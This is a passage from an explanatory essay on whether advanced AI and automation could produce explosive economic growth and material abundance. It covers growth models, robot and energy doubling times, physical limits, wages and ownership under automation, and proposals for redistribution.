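| Capital receives a growing share of income | Yes, slowly | In US business, 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023 |
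| Information technology makes up more of the capital stock | Yes, slowly | Nine large cloud companies are investing about twice as much in 2026 as in 2025 |

The figures for capital's share come from Jones and Tonetti. If the share kept rising at the pace of those 23 years, capital would not receive all income until about 2170. This is a poor way to predict a date, because higher profits can raise capital's share without any automation. The test could also miss an acceleration in growth, because in Jones and Tonetti's central simulation growth speeds up while capital's share hardly changes. Machines take over new tasks in that simulation, but the work they already do becomes cheaper.

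In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of how much improvements in AI raise national output, and described AI's measured contribution as small compared with its measured capabilities. Building a data centre adds to output even if nobody finds a good use for it, so a construction boom is little evidence that AI makes other industries more productive.

Firms report that AI has had little effect so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ivan Yotzov and others, who surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. Executives may not notice small gains, and they may be no better than others at predicting what AI will do next.

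In 2024, economists' forecasts of the gains from AI varied widely. Jones and Tonetti report that Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel calculated about 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be about 1 percent higher under the first forecast and about 7 percent higher under the second, and neither gain would be explosive.

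These figures leave out some of the benefits. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found people would want far more money to give up AI chatbots than AI companies earn from them. Conversable Economist suggests that longer and healthier lives could eventually matter more than faster growth. So someone who wants abundant medicines might have reason for hope even if output grew by 2 percent a year.

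The lack of a visible jump in productivity is only weak evidence against explosive growth. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* points out that earlier technologies took years or decades to affect economic data, because businesses had to change how they worked. Both the weak-link model and the explosive one allow for a slow start.

They make different predictions. Evidence for weak links would include AI taking over most office work while growth stayed near 2 percent, total spending on AI levelling off as AI got cheaper, and prices for building, repairs and care still rising faster than other prices. If AI research sped up sharply but workers in other industries became no more productive, that would support the distinction between narrow and broad capabilities.

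An explosion like the one Davidson and colleagues describe should appear in research before total output. Chip designers, drug developers and plant breeders would need less human effort for each improvement, reversing the trend that Bloom and colleagues found. AI companies would pay for more of their computers out of sales and rely less on investors. Productivity growth would then rise in one industry after another, including those that make physical goods.

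## How fast could robots, factories and energy supply grow?

People can copy software in seconds, but they have to build houses, hospitals and power stations. To make physical goods abundant, machines would have to multiply too, and they could do so fastest by building one another. Their growth rate depends on the doubling time, the time a system of mines, factories, power plants and robots takes to produce a second system like itself.

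Suppose a system of robots, factories and power plants contains $100 billion of machinery and makes $30 billion of new machinery a year. If $5 billion of that replaces worn-out machines, the system grows by 25 percent a year and doubles in about three years. If people also take $10 billion of its output for their own use, growth falls to 15 percent and doubling takes five years.

Ten doublings multiply anything by 1,024. According to Hanson's *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the world economy now doubles about every 15 years.

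| Doubling time | Growth per year | Output after 10 years | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 4.7% | 1.6 times | 150 years |
| 5 years | 15% | 4 times | 50 years |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 times | 10 years |

The system can only grow this way if it makes nearly all of its own parts. If people have to supply 5 percent of them, they must double their supply every time the system doubles. The RepRap project, which the engineer Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, shows the difficulty. RepRap is a 3-D printer designed to print its own parts. In 2008 one of the printers made the plastic parts for a working copy, which were about half of its parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People still had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the machine. RepRap's free designs helped make home 3-D printers cheap, but the printers never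 multiplied on their own.

### Automating production or research

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, compare what would happen if machines took over production with what would happen if they took over only research. In their simplest case, machines can do everything that workers do in production, and output is

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

Here *K* is the number of machines, *L* is the number of workers, *A* is the output per machine, and *B* is the output per worker. Since the output can be more machines, *A* is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Output then grows exponentially even if the machines never improve. If *A* also rises, growth speeds up. The number of robots might double one year and triple the next.

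A fixed resource such as land would slow this growth. Suppose 5 percent of all income goes to landowners and technology improves by 1 percent a year. In Trammell and Korinek's model, the economy grows by about 1.5 percent a year while production needs people, because only a third of income goes to the owners of machines and buildings, the part of the economy that can multiply. After full automation, that share rises to 95 percent and growth rises to 20 percent a year.

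Automating research alone has a less certain effect. Across the economy, it seems to take about three doublings of research effort to double productivity. At that ratio, automated research could not sustain growth unless the population also grew. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise long-run productivity growth only from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year.

The short-run effect could be much larger. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. These virtual researchers might soon work out how to automate production as well. Research alone could also make growth explode if its returns in every field are as high as they have been in computer chips.

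Machine-made abundance could arrive without a singularity, because machines that are merely as capable as people could multiply without improving themselves. Trammell and Korinek add that even expensive robots will eventually become worth building if wages keep rising. A singularity could also happen in software without bringing abundance, if there were too few robots and power stations to carry out the software's plans.

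### Estimates of the doubling time

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes three stages. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories using current physical technology copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar base this last estimate on living things and on how costs fall with experience, so it is much more speculative than the others.

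Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for robot factories from US government statistics, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much machinery and building space each one uses. Binder applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. The calculation uses the American economy of 2017, with robots and computers in place of all human workers but no other new technology.

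Growth could be this fast mainly because of reinvestment. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories today would be pointless because nobody would be free to work in them. If factories could also make robot workers, nearly all of their output could go into further growth.

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) adds the obstacles one at a time.

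| Obstacles included so far | Doubling time, factories run as today | Doubling time, factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computers | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Waiting for buildings and equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consuming part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

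The cost of robots hardly affects how fast the economy doubles, because it is small compared with the value of the labour they replace. A $30,000 robot that works day and night, replacing labour worth $30 an hour, pays for itself in six weeks. The economy doubles much more slowly because it also needs more steelworks, buildings and power plants.

These figures describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. Construction makes up about 20 percent of its output, up from about 5 percent today, and machinery makes up 17 percent, up from about 1 percent. Binder estimates that during the transition to such an economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. The prices of physical goods would rise in that period because investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and builders. Giving everyone the living standard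 of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which Binder thinks possible within about a decade of full automation.

Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion* doubted that chip factories could keep up. Binder replied that chips are only a small part of the machinery required. One commenter answered that money might not be enough to expand such a complicated industry quickly. This objection is strong because a new advanced chip factory takes four or five years to build, and an economy that doubled every year would grow at least 16-fold in that time. Older types of chip might be easier to make in large numbers.

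Another commenter asked who would buy a car every other day. If nobody wanted the goods, producers would have little reason to keep doubling production. Others suggested that countries might continue anyway to win an arms race, but an economy that doubled its weapons every year would not bring abundance to consumers.

Binder's method shows what is possible once machines can do all the work. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that it gives very little indication of how likely this is. The method is still useful evidence against the common doubt that physical production is too slow to grow explosively even with unlimited labour.

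### Robots in 2026

Today's robots are far from replacing all workers. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the number would double every eight years and grow a thousandfold in 80 years. The federation expects annual installations to grow by only about 7 percent a year from 2026 to 2029.

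Sales of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a very low base. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports that manufacturers shipped about 19,100 in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier. It gives a forecast of 60,000 for the whole year and 500,000 for 2030, which would mean that yearly sales double about every 16 months. The research firm IDC (2026) also expects more than 500,000 in 2030. Counterpoint Research has a higher count for 2026, with shipments passing 38,000 in the first nine months (reported in Eastmoney, 2026).

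Most of these robots do not make anything. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* finds that more than 60 percent of those shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research, or collecting data to train other robots. Only 13 percent went into manufacturing and 5 percent into logistics, according to Yang Liang's DoNews report on the same figures (2026). That is about 4,000 robots in six months. TechNode's figures put more than 70 percent in "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category may include robots that perform at events or guide shoppers. In October, Sellers's *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026) reported that most of the machines were still in laboratories and showrooms.

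Tesla has started making its Optimus robot on production lines in California. Le Fil Robotique's *Tesla lance la production du robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year. He also warned investors that production would grow slowly and with setbacks.

Robots' skills are still limited. *RoboHome* (2026) tested three AI control systems on household tasks with a simulated humanoid robot. None managed to carry a box in more than 35 percent of attempts, though each had learned from only 50 demonstrations per task. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) explains that general-purpose control systems still struggle in ordinary surroundings, where table heights, camera angles and the wording of instructions vary.

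Binder argues that robot bodies are already good enough and that only their control is lacking. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. An AI system as skilled as those operators could use the same kind of hardware immediately. This is a good reason not to extrapolate far from the slow progress of industrial robots. But nobody has yet shown that cheap robot hands can survive years of continuous factory work.

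### Delays that robots cannot remove

More workers can shorten some construction projects. Tesla's Shanghai car factory took 168 days to build, while most factories take one to two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests that robot crews working around the clock could build a factory in three to six months. In the model, adding a delay of about two years before buildings come into use would raise the economy's doubling time from about 11 months to about 17.

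Permits can take longer than construction. US environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. The International Energy Agency found that mines opened in the 2010s had taken more than 16 years to go from discovery to first production. AI could write and check the documents faster, but courts, landowners and local residents would still need time to decide. Binder expects competition to weaken such restrictions, because a country that allowed robot factories would soon be much richer than its neighbours.

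Biological processes also limit how fast medical research can go. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, unless doctors can rely on an earlier sign such as tumour size. An economy that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in that time. Factories could therefore become abundant long before doctors knew whether a treatment for ageing was safe.

### Molecular manufacturing

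Some advocates expect a much faster kind of factory. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", machines the size of large molecules that would build objects by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Assemblers could also build more assemblers. Drexler imagined each one copying itself every 1,000 seconds, so that a single assembler would become more than 68 billion after 36 doublings, in ten hours. He later favoured desktop factories full of tiny fixed machines, which would not need to copy themselves freely.

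Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work. He said that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would need "fingers" to hold every atom around the reaction site, and there is no room for that many. He also argued that the atoms the fingers carried would stick to them, because the fingers would be made of atoms too.

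Drexler replied in a published exchange in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already assemble molecules precisely without them. Smalley answered that enzymes need water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals, and asked what chemistry an assembler would use instead. Drexler said that machines could push molecules together without liquid.

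Smalley's objection about fingers misrepresented Drexler's proposal, but his question about chemistry was a good one. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build other molecular machines, but not that similar machines could build a car or a solar panel. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become, and recommended experiments.

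Progress since then has been slow. In 1989 IBM scientists first showed that the tip of a microscope could move single atoms, by writing the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2013 chemists led by David Leigh at the University of Manchester made a molecular machine that joined three amino acids in a set order. It took hours to add each one, while a ribosome adds several every second. Nobody has made a general-purpose assembler, and Binder considers the idea speculative and leaves it out of the series' estimates.

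Bacteria and algae show that very fast self-replication is physically possible. *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that the fastest kinds can double their numbers in about two hours. But they can't produce electricity or carry energy over long distances, so they could not run an industrial economy.

### Energy, heat and ores

Energy could limit the growth of ordinary factories before metals or robots do. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that in an economy powered by today's solar panels, the power industry would need about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace all its own equipment, and the whole economy would double in about 17 months.

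Binder's series also describes a solar power system designed to multiply as fast as possible. Its very thin panels would last one year instead of 25. Including batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system would generate as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days. It could double about every 16 days, counting the factories that make it and the time needed to build them. These figures are only calculations, and they rely on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Robots and chips would probably take longer to multiply than the panels.

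Trammell and Korinek point out that people use about 18 terawatts of power, less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. Exponential growth would use up even this supply quickly. Energy use that grows at a yearly rate *g* rises a thousandfold in ln 1,000 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which is 304 years at 2.3 percent growth and 26 years at 30 percent.

| Energy use | Multiple of today's | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
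|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's | 10 | 101 | 9 |
| Solar panels on all land | About 330 | 255 | 22 |
| A thousand times today's | 1,000 | 304 | 26 |
| All sunlight at the Earth's surface | About 5,000 | 375 | 32 |
| The Sun's entire output | About 20 trillion | 1,350 | 117 |

The figure for all land comes from Binder's series and leaves no room for farms, forests or cities. A thousandfold increase would therefore need another source, such as nuclear fusion. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but fusion reactors would add new heat. At a thousand times today's energy use, they would release about 35 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with the 3 or so that human activity has added since 1750, mainly by releasing greenhouse gases. The extra heat alone would warm the planet by about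 10 °C, and by more once the warmer air held more water vapour.

Ores are less of a problem at first. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so Binder expects even large increases in its cost to do little harm. Oil is the exception, because its cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. For the fast-growing solar power system, *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that caesium and iodine would run short at about 100 terawatts, though other designs could avoid caesium and seawater could supply iodine. Copper would last until about 1,000 terawatts, when the system would need about 90 percent of known reserves.

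Tenfold growth, roughly what Binder says would give everyone a wealthy American's standard of living, is well within these physical limits. If energy use also rose tenfold, solar panels on about 3 percent of the world's land could supply the energy. Energy use on Earth can't grow forever, but it can grow enough to provide what most people would consider abundance.

### Growing without more energy, or beyond the Earth

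Output can grow faster than energy use if each good takes less energy to make. The room for this is limited in basic materials, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, and decades of engineering have barely improved on this. Even if the whole economy became ten times as energy-efficient, growth of 30 percent a year would use up the gain in nine years, compared with a century at 2.3 percent.

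Economic output measures value, and producing more value does not always take more energy. A better medicine, film or chair may take no more energy to make than a worse one. The textbook chapter *Economic Growth Limits* nevertheless concludes that the economy cannot keep growing at a significant rate once physical growth stops. The usual argument is that if output grew a thousandfold while energy supply and prices stayed fixed, spending on energy would shrink to almost nothing as a share of the economy. One rich person could then buy the world's whole supply, which would be absurd for something everyone needs. The price would rise instead, and energy would hold back growth.

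This is a good argument against unlimited growth, but it doesn't establish how soon growth would stop. Output could rise many times over on a fixed energy supply if people mostly wanted better designs, care and entertainment, but not if they wanted larger houses and more flights.

Space offers far more energy, since the Sun gives out about 2 billion times as much as the Earth receives. Moving factories there would also solve the heat problem, though beaming the energy back to Earth would not. A 1980 NASA study sketched a factory for the Moon that would start with 100 tonnes of equipment and build a copy of itself from lunar soil in about a year. Nobody has built such a factory, which would need to make nearly all of its own parts, including electronics, far from any supplier. Most of what it produced would be of little use to people on Earth unless they could bring it down cheaply.

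## Would vastly greater output end scarcity?

If robots and power plants can multiply as fast as Binder calculates, physical output could rise more than tenfold within about a decade of full automation. The argument's last premise is that this would mean abundance for everyone. That depends on how much is enough, whether machines can supply what people want, and above all who owns the machines.

### How much output would be enough?

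In 2025 the world produced about $26,000 of goods and services per person, adjusted for price differences between countries, according to Statistics Times' *Gross World Product per capita* (2025). The United States produced $89,599 per person, according to Statistics Times' *GDP per capita of United States*. Raising the world average to the American level would therefore take about 3.5 times today's output per person. People's Archive of Rural India's *World Inequality Report 2026* similarly puts average incomes in North America and Oceania at 3.2 times the world average.

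The choice of rich country makes little difference. In UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025), income per person is $76,008 in Denmark and $64,053 in Germany. Aiming for the Danish level instead of the German one would add about nine years at 2 percent growth and less than one year at 30 percent.

| Goal | Multiple of today's level | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
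|---|---|---|---|---|
| American average for everyone, with output shared equally | 3.5 | 63 | 13 | 5 |
| The same, with half of today's working hours | 6.9 (output per hour) | 98 | 20 | 7 |
| American average for the poorest half of the world, with today's inequality | 22 | 155 | 32 | 12 |
| Ten times the American average for everyone, with output shared equally | 35 | 179 | 37 | 13 |

The third row is much higher than the first because the poorest half of the world's adults receive only 8 percent of its income, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*. Their average income is about a sixth of the world average, so sharing income equally would help them as much as a sixfold increase in output.

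All of these multiples are finite, so none of the goals requires a mathematical singularity. Growth on this scale has happened before. The World Inequality Lab estimates that average income rose from about €900 a year in 1800 to nearly €14,000 in 2025, a sixteenfold increase. Faster growth would still matter a great deal to people alive today. With 10 percent annual growth, a 40-year-old would be 53 when the world reached the American average, compared with 103 at 2 percent.

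Meeting basic needs takes much less output than ending scarcity. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* reports that about 10 percent of people still live in extreme poverty, on less than $3 a day. Even if they had nothing, giving each of them $3 a day would cost about 0.4 percent of world output, plus the cost of delivering it. The world already produces enough to end extreme poverty but has not done so.

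### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. The economic problem of people not having enough might be solved by then, he wrote, if there were no important wars or increase in population. He thought people would still want some work to feel contented, but that fifteen hours a week would be enough for most of them.

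| | Keynes's forecast for 2030 | Britain today | United States today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person, compared with 1930 | 4–8 times | About 5 times | About 7 times |
| Yearly hours per worker (about 2,300 in both countries in 1929) | About 750 | About 1,500 | About 1,800 |

Keynes was right about income, despite a world war and a fourfold increase in the world's population. But working hours have fallen less than he predicted, by about a third in Britain and a fifth in the United States. These figures leave out the extra years people now spend in education and retirement compared with 1930.

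One explanation is that most workers did not receive their share of the gains. In Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* (2012), Keynes's biographer Robert Skidelsky writes that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that. In *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015), Friedman also considers rising inequality the main reason. But this can be only part of the answer, because the typical American family's income has more than doubled since the late 1940s, while a full-time job still takes about 40 hours a week.

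People also found new things to want. Nobody in 1930 could buy antibiotics or a mobile phone at any price. An American on average pay could now earn the average income of 1930 by working about five hours a week, but would find few homes or doctors at 1930 standards and prices. Higher wages also make free time more expensive, because each hour off means giving up more pay.

Employers and governments also influence working hours. Germans work about 450 fewer hours a year than Americans, partly because their unions and laws secured longer holidays. A fifteen-hour week may therefore still be possible, but Keynes's mistake does show that people do not automatically stop working or wanting more when their incomes reach a level their grandparents would have considered ample.

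### Goods that machines cannot multiply

Keynes thought people could satisfy their absolute needs, which they feel regardless of what others have. He was less sure about relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that these needs become more important as countries grow richer. He called goods "positional" if they are scarce for social reasons or if their value falls as more people have them. A university degree helps someone get a desirable job partly because other applicants lack one. If everyone earns a degree, employers can require a second one, and the number of desirable jobs stays the same.

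Higher incomes do not make goods in fixed supply less scarce. Suppose a hundred households want to live in ten houses beside a lake, and each is willing to spend a fifth of its income on one. If every income rises tenfold, so does the price, and the same ten households live by the lake. The other ninety can buy far more of everything else.

A society can reduce this competition by having more kinds of success. Someone who will never be rich or famous can be the best gardener on the street or win the local chess tournament. But this helps only people who care about those contests, and each contest still has only one winner.

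Land is scarce mainly in particular places. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect the very rich to bid up the price of the most beautiful beaches, but not of ordinary houses around Kansas City. The history of housing supports Hirsch. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger found in 2017 that rising land prices explained about 80 percent of the increase in house prices in rich countries since the Second World War.

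Some of that scarcity comes from laws that limit building. In *Abundance* (2025), the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson argue that American cities could have far more homes if they allowed people to build them. Taller buildings can house more people near a city centre, but adding homes beside a quiet lake would make it less quiet.

Human attention is limited because each person has only 24 hours in a day. Giving one person an hour of undivided attention takes an hour of someone else's time, so people on average cannot receive more of it than they give. AI tutors and companions could provide unlimited conversation, which many people might accept as a substitute. Others would still want a human teacher or friend.

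The same preference could keep some people in work. Trammell and Korinek report Korinek's conjecture that customers may still want humans for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, even when machines can do everything. They add that total spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen towards zero, although cars and motorboats long ago replaced them for most purposes. Such services cannot become nearly free if the people who provide them have high incomes and must be paid to give up their leisure.

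Political power is also limited, because one group can gain influence over a decision only if another loses some. Machines could make everyone richer without giving anyone a larger say in how their country is run, and they could reduce the influence of people whose work nobody needs.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what would remain scarce at "technological maturity", when people have nearly every capability that physics allows. He thinks people could still compete for status and might work long hours to outdo one another, however rich they were. They might also pay for things because a human made them or because tradition required it.

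Bostrom takes population growth seriously as a threat to abundance. If output stopped growing at a thousand times today's level and population grew by 1 percent a year, output per person would fall back to today's level in about 700 years. Falling birth rates make this seem remote, but digital minds could copy themselves much faster than people have children. Lasting abundance might therefore require some limit on reproduction. Settling space would only delay the problem, because a population that kept doubling would eventually outgrow the territory it could reach, even at the speed of light.

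Bostrom also thinks purpose could become scarce. When machines take over jobs, people can still exercise, study and bring up children. But if a pill keeps people fit and a machine can raise children better than their parents, people have less practical reason to do even those things. He suggests that they could set themselves challenges, as they do in games, or keep up traditions that only people can continue. This problem arises from abundance, so it does not show that abundance is impossible.

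### Wages when machines can do everything

Most people get their income from work, so abundance for everyone depends partly on how automation affects wages. Trammell and Korinek show that output can grow explosively while wages rise, stagnate or fall.

Today machines and workers mostly complement each other. A builder with a crane can do more than a builder without one, so investment in machines raises wages. If a robot can do exactly what the builder does, adding more robots doesn't raise the builder's wage. A builder who produced $30 of value an hour before the robots arrived still produces $30 an hour afterwards. Output grows with the number of robots while wages stay the same, so workers' share of total income shrinks towards zero.

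Wages can rise quickly if the robots are good but imperfect substitutes. Suppose output is

*Y* = (0.5√*K* + 0.5√*L*)<sup>2</sup>

where *K* is the amount of machinery and *L* is the number of workers, which stays at 1. The elasticity of substitution is 2, so firms can replace workers fairly easily, but people remain slightly better at some things.

| Machinery | Output | Wages, compared with the start | Workers' share of income |
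|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 30 | 5.5 times | 9% |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 50.5 times | 1% |

In this example, workers end up fifty times richer even though almost all income goes to the owners of machines, so workers' pay can rise while their share of income falls.

Wages can fall if investors buy fewer of the tools that make workers productive. Suppose investors can put money either into robots that work alone or into tools for people. As robots improve, investors buy fewer tools, and each worker produces less. If tool owners receive a third of the income from human work with tools, a fourfold improvement in robots halves wages. Wages rise only if the technology that people use improves more than half as fast as the robots do.

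A fixed supply of land can also push wages down. As robots fill the available land, each extra unit of work adds less output, whether a robot or a person does it. If robots can replace people perfectly and only robots improve, wages fall towards zero. But wages can still rise if robots are imperfect substitutes. For example, if landowners receive 5 percent of income, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between robots and people is below 20.

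Wages could also rise first and fall later. While some tasks still need people, automation moves workers into those tasks, where abundant machinery makes their work more valuable. In a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages then drop when the last of these tasks are automated. Trammell and Korinek say the eventual drop depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check, so rising wages during early automation would not show that wages will keep rising.

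### Who owns the machines and the land?

If wages make up little of total income, people's living standards depend on what they own. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of people in the United States have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 percent own no shares. Poorer Americans hold half of their wealth in housing, which would probably gain less from automation than shares in robot companies. Many of the fastest-growing companies do not sell shares to the public. Private firms now hold 19 percent of US corporate capital, up from 8 percent in 2000.

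Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. The American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from wealth and every kind of wealth earned the same return, the figure for income would also be 0.75. The highest on record for income in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

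The poorest half of adults worldwide own 2 percent of wealth, according to the World Inequality Lab. If income were distributed like wealth, their share of income would fall from 8 percent to 2 percent. World output would then have to quadruple to keep their average income the same, which would take about 15 years at 10 percent growth. People who owned nothing would get no income from capital, however fast output grew.

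Poor countries could also lose their best way of catching up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could combine cheap labour with imported machines and methods. Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to disappear when machines replace labour. Natural resources would not make up for it, because they account for only about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

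The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that workers' share of income would reach zero only in an extreme case, where machines either were perfect substitutes for people or kept earning high enough returns forever, no matter how many there were. Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. An investor who wants a 5 percent return on a $100,000 machine needs it to earn $10,000 in a year when it loses 5 percent of its value, but $55,000 in a year when it loses half. The need for higher earnings could stop investment while people still earned a substantial share of income.

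Albrecht is right that capital's share of income could keep rising without reaching 100 percent. But robot factories that doubled every year or two would earn enough to cover even rapid obsolescence, at least until land or energy ran short. Inequality would also be a serious problem well before capital's share reached 100 percent. If capital received 80 percent of income, people with no capital would have to live on part of the other 20 percent.

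### Would competition pass on the gains?

Some technologists expect markets to spread the benefits without any redistribution. The investor Marc Andreessen makes this case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). If many companies can run robots, each has to lower its prices to keep customers, and the savings go to buyers instead of owners. He cites Nordhaus, who estimated in 2004 that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value their innovations created in the postwar United States and that most of the rest went to consumers.

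This is good evidence that competition can turn cheaper production into cheaper goods. But those consumers had wages to spend, and as Moravec saw, low prices do not help people who have no money. Competition also works badly where a few companies control an essential technology, and it cannot create more land to bring down the price. Suppose a household spends $30,000 a year, including $6,000 for the location of its home. If everything else became 99 percent cheaper, the household would need $6,240. If richer neighbours then bid the cost of the location up to $12,000, it would need $12,240. That would still be a large gain for anyone with a pension or some savings.

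### Cash, ownership or public services

Cash payments are the most familiar remedy. Elon Musk has predicted a "universal high income", and in May 2025 Dario Amodei suggested taxing AI companies' revenue to pay for redistribution. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a tax-funded basic income if nearly all income goes to capital.

Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of the country's output. If output grew tenfold, the same payment would cost about 1 percent of output. The usual worry that payments discourage work would also matter less if machines did the work. However, most government revenue now comes from taxes on wages. *Building The New Equilibrium Economy* (Humm, 2026) notes that welfare states depend on paid work, so governments would have to find another source of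 money just as more people needed it. Recipients would also depend on politicians who no longer needed their labour and could cut the payments.

Shared ownership would give people a claim on the machines themselves. In a July 2025 interview with the comedian Theo Von, Sam Altman said he would rather people owned a share of what AI produces than received a basic income. The writer Nathan Gardels and the investor Nicolas Berggruen advocate "universal basic capital", under which everyone would own investments that grow with the economy. Norway already has a version of this, a public investment fund built from oil revenue. The fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian.

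Few governments have oil money to invest, so most would have to tax existing owners. Trammell and Patel recommend high taxes on large fortunes, especially inheritances, to fund wider ownership. They accept that this would slow growth and encourage investors to move abroad. If investors earned 5 percent a year and put all new investment in a country with lower taxes, that country would have twice the capital of a rival that started out equally rich in around a decade. At returns of 100 percent, it would take less than a year. A lasting tax might therefore require an agreement among most of the world's governments. People given shares could also sell them and spend the money, and they would have no wages to help them recover.

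Albrecht objects that while people still work, taxing capital leaves them with fewer tools and lower wages. This is a strong objection to heavy capital taxes now, but it would weaken if machines stopped raising wages. Taxes on land avoid the problem, since landowners cannot move their land or produce less of it. But as long as owners of land and other natural resources receive only about 5 percent of income from them, taxing that income cannot raise more than that share.

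Under public provision, governments would supply essentials directly. Zohran Mamdani won the 2025 election for mayor of New York with promises of free buses, free childcare and city-owned grocery shops. His campaign was about the cost of living, not AI, but robots could make such services much cheaper to provide. Public provision protects people from price rises better than cash does. It works better for vaccinations, schools and buses, which many people need in a similar form, than for clothes or holidays. Without prices, officials have to guess what people want, and they may respond slowly when a service is poor.

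| Proposal | Advocates | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Musk, Amodei, Bond and Kremens | People depend on a government that may not need them |
| Shared ownership | Altman, Gardels and Berggruen, Trammell and Patel | Owners can move their investments to avoid the taxes that would pay for it |
| Public provision | Mamdani | Officials may provide the wrong things or provide them badly |

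All three depend on people keeping political power. According to one theory of democracy, industrial workers won the vote because factories needed them and they could organize. If so, full automation could weaken democracy, and a government with robot soldiers might have little to fear from protest. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive, because people can also demand a say if they can cause serious disruption. They expect redistribution to be easier in a democracy after full automation, since high taxes would no longer discourage anyone from working hard. But both arguments assume that voters act before a small group of owners can ignore them.

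### Is abundance a matter of organization?

Many socialists think people could already have abundance. In *Automation and the Future of Work* (2020), the historian Aaron Benanav argues that abundance is a social relationship, not a level of technology. In his view, people live in abundance when they know they will always have what they need, and a society could guarantee this by sharing necessary work and its products. In a 2024 paper, Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan estimated that 30 percent of the energy and materials the world now uses could give 8.5 billion people decent housing, food, health care, education and transport.

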